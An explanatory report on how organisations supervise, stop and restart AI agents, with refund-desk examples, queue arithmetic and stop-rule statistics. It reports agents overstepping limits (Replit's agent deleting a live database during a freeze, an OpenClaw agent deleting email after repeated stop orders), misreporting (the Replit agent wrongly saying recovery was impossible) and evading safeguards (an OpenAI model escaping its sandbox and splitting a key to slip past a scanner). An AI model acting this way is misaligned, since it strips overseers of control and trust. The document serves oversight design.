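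After a costly mistake, managers may want a senior person to approve all similar work. Amazon was widely reported as an example in March 2026, after several outages of its shopping website. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, summarised a Financial Times report that senior engineers would have to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. But Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools are "false". It says only one of the outages involved such a tool, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

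*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents obtained by CNBC in which a senior vice president promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. "Controlled friction" could mean many things besides senior approval, so the sign-off rule remains disputed and is too uncertain to cite as an established example.

A related measure, peer review, is better documented. Amazon says it introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use, after an interruption to a cost-tracking service in its cloud business in December 2025. It blames the interruption on misconfigured access permissions, not AI. The reviewer is a colleague, who need not be senior, and Amazon hasn't reported whether the reviews have prevented any errors.

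Whether peers or senior engineers review changes affects how long the changes wait. Suppose 12 engineers each submit two AI-assisted changes an hour and a review takes six minutes. If three senior engineers reviewed them all, each would spend 48 minutes of every hour reviewing, and the average change would wait 6.5 minutes. If a better coding agent then let the 12 engineers produce 19% more changes, the average wait would grow to 36 minutes and the senior engineers would have almost no time for anything else. If the 12 engineers reviewed one another's work instead, each would spend 12 minutes an hour reviewing before the increase and about 14 after it.

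Senior engineers may still catch mistakes that colleagues miss, especially if they remember why a system works as it does. One of them might have known that the wiki was out of date. A team could get much of that benefit by requiring senior approval only for changes that could bring down the whole site, or by giving seniors time to correct the wiki. Roytburg also notes that Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October. Neither she nor Amazon says how many of those jobs were held by potential reviewers. But an organisation that adds approvals while it loses experienced staff can expect longer review queues.

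### What each remedy costs

The table compares seven remedies for a refund desk with three specialists and 28.5 cases an hour, where the average wait is 36 minutes. The calculations use the same assumptions as before.

| Remedy | Effect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give workers wider authority | If they settle 4.5 of the 28.5 cases, the wait falls to 6.5 minutes | Less consistent decisions, and larger mistakes before a specialist sees them |
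| Decide exceptions in advance | The same effect for the same number of cases, and one rule can settle a whole lorryload | The policy owner's time; a bad rule repeats its mistake in every case |
| Put the most harmful cases first | If a fifth are urgent, those wait about 2 minutes and the others 45 | No extra capacity, and someone has to rank the cases correctly |
| Call in reserve staff | A fourth specialist cuts the wait to just over 2 minutes | Pay and training for people whom the desk often won't need |
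| Automate part of the review | Removes cases that a program can check against a record | The program may share the agent's blind spots |
| Set a default while cases wait | The queue is as long as before, but waiting does less harm | Some defaults will turn out to be wrong |
| Slow the agent's intake | Fewer cases arrive, starting at once | Customers wait elsewhere, or the retailer loses business |

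Raising the workers' limit is the simplest remedy when the cases in the queue are only just above it, like the $120 kettle. If many cases are between $100 and $150 and the team leader nearly always agrees with the worker, a higher limit would let few mistakes through. If she often disagrees, her review is catching real mistakes.

Deciding exceptions in advance works best for surges, because the cases in a surge usually share a cause that can be written into a rule, as with Waymo's blackout marking. Such a rule needs an end date or someone to switch it off. Otherwise the agent would keep applying it after the reason for it had gone, for example if power had returned to half the district or the carrier had caught up with its deliveries.

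Ranking cases by harm doesn't make the specialists work faster. In the table, the urgent cases gain 34 minutes each, and the other cases together lose as much time as the urgent ones gain. That is worthwhile if the urgent cases are blocked ambulances and the rest are ordinary traffic delays. At a refund desk, the ranking could easily favour whoever complains most, so it should depend on facts such as the sum at stake or a deadline the customer can't move. Low-priority cases also need a time limit for an answer, or they could wait indefinitely in a busy week.

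Companies can prepare for rare emergencies by keeping staff in reserve. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Cummings calls on the US government to make sure that robotaxi companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. California's vehicle regulator said it was drafting rules on how responsive remote drivers must be. A reserve large enough for a citywide blackout would have little to do on almost every other day, so it would be very expensive and its staff would lose practice. Training other staff to help for an hour or two is cheaper, but it works only if they can start quickly. Waymo had less than an hour between the surge in requests and the suspension of its service.

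People are often the largest part of the running cost, so organisations look for alternatives. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey estimate for a bank's customer-service AI agent. Human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the costs that rise with use, and running the language model made up 20% to 25%. On those figures, halving the human work would save more than a third of these costs, while halving the price of the model would save about a tenth. The estimate is second-hand, covers one kind of agent, and is cited by an executive whose company sells software. It also leaves out the cost of reviewers' mistakes and customers' waiting time.

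Automated review is easiest when the answer is already in a record, such as a delivery date. Having a program review a bereaved customer's request would shorten the specialists' queue, but such requests are sent there so that a person can consider them.

What happens by default while a case waits matters most when the queue is long, which is also when people are least able to correct it. Waymo's cars waited where they were until an assistant answered. This is cautious for a single car at a quiet junction, but dozens of stationary cars can block an ambulance. According to Smith, a car that pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that can always reach a safer position. At the refund desk, the agent's refusal usually stands until a specialist reviews it. The retailer could instead pay small refunds automatically if no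 specialist has objected within a day. It would lose some money on claims that a specialist would have refused, but customers would no longer lose out because it has too few specialists.

Slowing the agent's intake is the only remedy in the table that an organisation can apply within minutes to almost any kind of surge. Waymo did it by suspending rides. The retailer could let the agent answer fewer requests per hour and tell the other customers when to expect a reply. Those customers would still be waiting, but the agent wouldn't yet have refused them a refund or cancelled a label that somebody must later restore. Slowing intake is a poor permanent solution, because a retailer that always needs it has more automation than its specialists can support.

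On the morning when 40 parcels are late, the retailer could combine several of these. A count of refusals involving late deliveries triggers an alert after the first few cases. The agent stops sending such refusals and tells customers they will hear by the next day, and their return labels stay valid. The policy owner, or her deputy with a temporary rule, decides that the 30 days run from delivery. A program checks the carrier's dates and the agent pays the refunds. If four of the 40 customers dispute the recorded date, only those four cases reach the specialists. They can handle them in about 40 minutes alongside the usual 24 cases an hour.

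## Stopping an agent

Overriding and escalating deal with one case at a time while the agent keeps running. Suppose a fault makes the refund agent pay some customers twice. By the time a worker notices, it has overpaid 15 customers by $60 each. Asking for the money back achieves little while the agent is still overpaying others, so she has to stop the agent first.

### How much to stop

| What the worker stops | At the refund desk | What keeps running | When it is enough |
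|---|---|---|---|
| One action | Cancel a payment that hasn't gone out yet | The rest of the case | The agent chose one wrong step |
| One case | Take a customer's case away from the agent | The agent's other cases | Something unusual about this case causes the errors |
| One agent | End one running copy | The other copies | That copy has kept a wrong fact or lost an instruction |
| Every agent of a kind | Suspend all copies that share a model, a tool or a set of instructions | Workers and other kinds of agent | The fault is in something the copies share |

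How many copies of an agent to stop depends on the cause of the problem, which people often don't know yet. If the payment tool wrongly reports successful payments as failed, every copy will try again and pay twice, so stopping one barely helps. When money is leaving the company, it is safer to stop every copy and then let the unaffected ones resume. If the problem is one odd refusal, stopping every copy would keep hundreds of customers waiting for no benefit.

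Pausing an agent keeps its unfinished work in place so that it can continue later. Shutting it down ends the run. Undoing reverses what the agent has already done. Neither pausing nor shutting down does this, so the 15 customers would still have the extra $900. A paused agent may also resume with the wrong assumption that caused the trouble, or with facts that went out of date during the pause.

### Asking the agent to stop, or making it stop

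An instructed stop is a message that tells the agent to stop, or a standing order not to act. It works only if the software delivers the message in time, the message stays in the text the model works from, and the model's next output complies. An enforced stop takes away the agent's ability to act. A supervisor can end the program the agent runs in, or withdraw its credentials, the keys and passwords that other systems use to recognise it. Without valid credentials, the agent's next request to a payment system, for example, will be rejected whatever the model generates.

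A typed message can also trigger an enforced stop, if the software checks for the word "stop" and ends the run without involving the model. To the person typing, this may look identical to sending the model an instruction to stop, so an organisation should find out which kind of stop it has before it needs one. It should also check the stop button that Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require for high-risk systems, since a button that only sends the model a message gives an instruction rather than enforcing a stop.

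Enforced stops can have gaps too. Some systems issue temporary keys that keep working until they expire, even after someone closes the account. An agent may also have started other programs that keep running after it stops. And if the agent works through a team leader's account, revoking its credentials also locks her out just when she needs to check the payments.

### The code freeze at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a software development platform. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

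Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", under which the agent was not supposed to change anything. SaaStr's *Replit’s New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, his company's own account, counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But nothing enforced the freeze. The app used the same database for development and live data, which SaaStr admits it hadn't realised, and the agent still had permission to delete records there.

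The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the database was impossible, which was also wrong. Replit's documentation described a rollback feature, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out, and the data was recovered. Nolan writes that Lemkin recovered it himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin told Nolan that he would challenge such a claim by an agent in future. After a stop, people should take recovery advice from the documentation or the supplier. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is no more reliable as evidence of why it deleted the data.

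The damage was limited partly by luck. *How to prevent AI agent from dropping your production database*, a blog post by Bytebase, which sells database controls, puts the loss at about 100 hours of work and no revenue, because the app had no commercial users yet.

Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate development and live databases, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit's *Development and production* now states that the agent can't modify the live database and can access its data only through a read-only copy. That limit would have prevented the deletion even if the agent had ignored every warning.

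Even with the new limit, if the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes it from the live one too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection depends on the user reading the warning. SaaStr also noted that a planning mode wouldn't truly enforce a code freeze. Users can choose to stay in that mode, but doing so doesn't lock the code.

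### The inbox that kept shrinking

In February 2026, an AI agent kept deleting email after its user, Summer Yue, told it to stop. Yue is director of alignment at Meta; alignment is the field of making AI systems act as people intend. The agent was built with OpenClaw, open-source software that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. The press reports all rely on Yue's posts and screenshots, but these are detailed and include the times of her messages.

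Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, this had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In her real inbox, the agent began trashing or archiving hundreds of emails. The screenshot that Willison (2026) describes shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 p.m., "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer and ended every process on it.

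Yue blamed compaction, in which software shortens the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can continue. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and she believes her original instruction was lost as a result. She wasn't certain this was the whole explanation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had earlier deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find and might have missed one. The agent later wrote that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, but she had just repeated the instruction in her question, so the reply doesn't show whether the agent had retained it before then.

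Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why three new messages failed to stop it. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the software ends a run if a message consists only of a phrase on a fixed list. By default, it passes any other message to the agent as guidance the next time it calls the model, which is probably why Yue's messages didn't end the run. A test version numbered for 24 February, the day after Willison's post, added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list, according to the release notes for OpenClaw (2026). The list now also includes "stop don't do anything", so any of Yue's three messages should end a run today. The release notes don't mention her, but the additions suggest that the earlier software treated at least some of her messages as ordinary conversation.

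A longer list of stop phrases is an improvement, though "stop deleting my email" still isn't on it. People in a hurry don't choose their words carefully, so a button in the chat app would be more dependable. OpenClaw's instructions for ending a background process are weaker still, because they rely on the user asking the agent to end it. An organisation that uses such software should also be able to use another device to cut off the agent's access to email.

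### Paid but not recorded

Even an enforced stop can leave work half done. To make a $60 refund, the retailer's agent tells the payment provider to send the money, enters the refund in the order system, emails the customer and closes the case. If a supervisor who is trying to prevent duplicate refunds withdraws the agent's credentials after the first step, the customer has the money but the order system shows no refund. A worker who finds the open case, or the agent when it restarts, may then pay the customer again.

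*Panic Stop*, part of the documentation for the small agent project GoClaw, lists network requests already in progress among the limits of the project's emergency stop. If a retailer's agent has already sent a payment instruction, the retailer can stop waiting for the response, but the payment provider may still send the money.

The supervisor puts the case in a safe state by locking it against any new payment, marking the payment's status as unknown and assigning the case to a named worker. Leaving the case open isn't safe, because somebody may pay it.

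| When the stop takes effect | What is true | What the worker does |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment instruction | No money has moved | Decides the refund herself |
| While the provider is processing it | Nobody at the retailer knows whether the money will go | Keeps the case locked and checks the payment's reference number with the provider |
| After payment but before the record | The customer has $60 and the order system shows nothing | Enters the refund with its original date and reference |
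| After the record but before the email | The accounts are right, but the customer doesn't know | Sends the email |

If the customer was entitled to the refund, finishing the record is enough. If not, the retailer needs a compensating step, a new action that offsets an earlier one. It might ask the customer to return the money, or decide to bear the loss. Either way, the records should show both the payment and what followed, because deleting the payment from the order system would leave the accounts wrong.

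Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this approach in *Sagas* (1987), a paper about long database operations. They divided each operation into steps and paired every step with another that could compensate for it. If the operation failed halfway, the system could run the compensating steps for those it had completed. Some actions, such as sending a misleading email, can be only partly compensated for, or not at all.

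Restoring a whole database to an earlier time can be a poor substitute. Replit's *Data recovery* describes doing this with a live database, which suits deleted records like Lemkin's. But if the retailer restored its order system to 9 a.m. to remove the morning's errors, it would also erase the records of correct refunds, leaving many more refunds that it had paid but not recorded.

The retailer can prepare for interruptions by having the agent record "about to pay $60" and a unique reference before it sends the payment instruction. A payment provider that accepts only one payment per reference will reject a duplicate. In an emergency, a supervisor could first withdraw the agent's permission to pay, and leave a separate program running to record payments already sent.

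### Anyone may stop, few may restart

Many organisations would benefit from letting any worker stop an agent but only a few people restart it. The worker nearest the problem usually sees it first, and a short stop normally does less harm than a continuing fault. Restarting requires more knowledge, because someone has to judge whether the fault has gone. US safety rules for offshore oil and gas apply the same principle. Everyone on a platform may stop work that poses an imminent danger, but only the person with "ultimate work authority" may decide it is safe to resume.

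The principle that anyone may stop an agent assumes that stopping is safe. A car that stops in a junction can block an ambulance, and an agent stopped midway through the payroll can leave half the staff unpaid. For such work, designers have to create a state in which the agent can safely stop before they let people stop it. The right to stop an agent should also be limited to workers. If customers or other agents could halt every refund, a prank or a software fault could shut down the refund desk.

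Restricting restarts also discourages workers from stopping an agent. If a stop at 9 a.m. lasts until the policy owner returns from lunch, they will hesitate to use it. Toyota's assembly lines avoid much of this problem. A worker who notices a fault pulls a cord, which summons a team leader while the line keeps moving. The line stops only if they haven't solved the problem by the time the car reaches the end of that work area. Most pulls therefore disrupt production very little, and the team leader who can clear them is close by.

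At the refund desk, a worker could stop one case or one agent and have the team leader restart it within minutes. She could also stop every refund agent, but the team leader would have to join her at once to confirm or narrow the stop. If the team leader were away, a deputy would take the call. The stop would remain in force, because a fault causing double payments shouldn't resume just because a call went unanswered.

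### Do workers use the power?

People who have the right to stop something may not feel free to use it. In March 2010, weeks before the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, consultants surveyed its crew for the rig's owner, Transocean. In July, The New York Times reported that only about half of the workers interviewed felt they could report a risky situation without reprisal. The question was about reporting, but stopping the work would presumably have taken at least as much nerve.

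Toyota managers have treated a fall in cord pulls as a possible warning. Mike Rother's *Toyota Kata* (2009) describes a plant where pulls dropped from about 1,000 a shift to 700. The plant's president reminded workers to pull the cord for every problem, because they might have stopped asking for help. One story and one survey can't show how often workers let a danger pass, and both come from physical work, where a fault may be easier to see than a wrong payment. But they suggest that an organisation should worry if nobody ever stops its agents.

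Fear of blame affects stopping an agent more than most decisions because everyone can see who made a needless stop, whereas several people may have failed to notice a fault that ran all morning. Managers may also misjudge how many needless stops to expect. If a 15-minute stop costs $50 and catching a real fault saves $2,000, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 2.5%. At that threshold, 39 out of 40 stops would be unnecessary, and a manager who reprimanded workers for them would be discouraging sensible decisions.

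The disruption from false stops adds up. Customers wait, work stays half finished, and colleagues may start treating each stop as another false alarm. The better remedy is to make each stop less disruptive, for example by narrowing its scope or speeding up the first check. Reprimands should be for people who misuse the power, such as a worker who stops the agent every Friday to leave early. The retailer could also run unannounced drills in a test system, with an agent that obviously overpays, and measure how long workers take to stop it.

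### A rule for stopping automatically

Workers may not notice a gradual rise in errors, because each person sees only a few of them. A rule can count for them. Suppose they normally record two policy conflicts a day, meaning agent outputs that break the retailer's policy. If conflicts occur independently, the chance of exactly k in a day with an average of m is

e^(−m) × m^k / k!

which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. With an average of two, the chances of zero to five conflicts add up to 98.3%, so a normal day brings six or more about 1.7% of the time. If a fault raises the average to eight, six or more occur on about 81% of days. A rule that stops the agent at the sixth conflict would therefore catch such a fault on its first day about four times out of five.

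| Stop the agent at | Chance on a normal day | False stops a year | Chance of stopping on the first day at eight a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 conflicts | 5.3% | About 19 | 90% |
| 6 conflicts | 1.7% | About 6 | 81% |
| 7 conflicts | 0.5% | 1 or 2 | 69% |

Most stops could still be false if faults are rare. If there is a 1% chance on any given day that the average has risen to eight, only about a third of the stops at six conflicts would be due to a real fault. That is acceptable if a team leader can check the six cases in half an hour, but disruptive if each stop closes the desk for a day.

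The daily rule is poor at detecting a smaller rise. If the average doubles to four conflicts a day, it stops the agent on the first day only 21% of the time. A second rule could stop the agent when conflicts over five days total 18 or more. Each rule catches the doubling within five days about 70% of the time, but over five normal days the daily rule has an 8% chance of stopping the agent unnecessarily, compared with 1.4% for the five-day rule. The daily rule is still worth having because it responds faster to a large jump.

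Both rules count only the conflicts that somebody notices. If the workers' catch rate halves while the agent's errors double, the count stays at two and neither rule is triggered. The desk should check the catch rate by planting errors, and leave those out of the count. It should also raise the threshold on busy days, since twice as many refunds normally produce about twice as many conflicts. When conflicts share a cause, such as the delayed lorry, it makes more sense to hold the affected refusals than to stop every refund.

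A single severe event should be enough to stop an agent, whatever the conflict count. The deletion of Lemkin's database would have counted as one conflict, well within the normal range for a day. Such an event can do more harm than years of ordinary conflicts, and it is stronger evidence of a serious fault. Suppose a sound agent sends money to a stranger's account on one day in 10,000, while an agent with a serious fault does so on one day in 20. If the chance of such a fault was 1% before the payment, one such payment raises it to about 83%.

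The retailer should list these severe events in advance so that nobody has to debate them at the time. The list might include paying a stranger, deleting live records, exposing another customer's data, continuing after a stop and trying to get round a limit. Some reports will be mistaken, but a team leader can check one payment quickly while the agent waits.

### Restarting after a stop

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a pause and a restart. OpenAI had given a limited number of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block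 outside access, and then submitted the results to GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access key, so the model split the key into two disguised pieces and reassembled it later. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI decided that checking single actions wasn't enough.

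OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to retain instructions better over long runs. It also built a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session so the user can check the work and decide whether to continue. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

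The sequence is sensible, but outsiders can't tell how well it worked. OpenAI doesn't report the number of replays or the share of unwanted actions that the safeguards caught, and it graded the severity itself. One "low-severity" miss was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill on that machine, which did nothing only because it timed out. Letting users dismiss false alarms keeps interruptions short, but it also lets the person who most wants the work finished decide whether it is safe to continue. Later that summer, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment. That doesn't show that the restored model was at fault, but a few weeks without incidents are only weak evidence about the risk of rare events.

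The retailer could set the following conditions for restarting its refund agent after the double payments.

| Condition | How the retailer meets it |
|---|---|
| Someone has found the cause, or removed the permission that did the harm | The payment tool was reporting successful payments as failed |
| Workers have settled every unfinished case | They compare the provider's list of payments with the order system from 9:10 until the stop |
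| The remedy is enforced | The provider rejects a second payment with the same reference |
| Repeated tests no longer produce the fault | Staff replay the 15 cases in a test system, along with ordinary refunds that should still go through |
| A named person approves the restart in writing | The policy owner or her deputy, after reading the results |
| The restart is limited | The agent handles a tenth of refunds at first, and workers check all of them |

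If nobody can find the cause, the retailer could let the agent draft refunds for workers to pay. If the count triggered the stop by chance, the full list would be excessive, and the team leader could restart the agent once she has seen that the six conflicts have ordinary, unrelated causes.

One successful replay is weak evidence that a fault is gone, and OpenAI acknowledges that its own replays didn't always reproduce the original action. If an unfixed fault occurs in 10% of runs, staff would need 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

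A limited restart also needs its own threshold. With a tenth of the refunds, the normal average falls to 0.2 conflicts a day, so a threshold of six would be useless. Stopping at two gives about the same rate of false stops as before. But if the fault remains and conflicts are four times as frequent as normal, the chance of catching it on the first day is only 19%, compared with 81% at full volume. The retailer should therefore run the limited restart long enough for a fault to appear, and not expand it after just one day with few conflicts.

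Whoever approves the restart should also tell the worker who stopped the agent what the investigation found. If it found nothing wrong, she especially needs to hear that stopping was reasonable, or she may wait too long next time.
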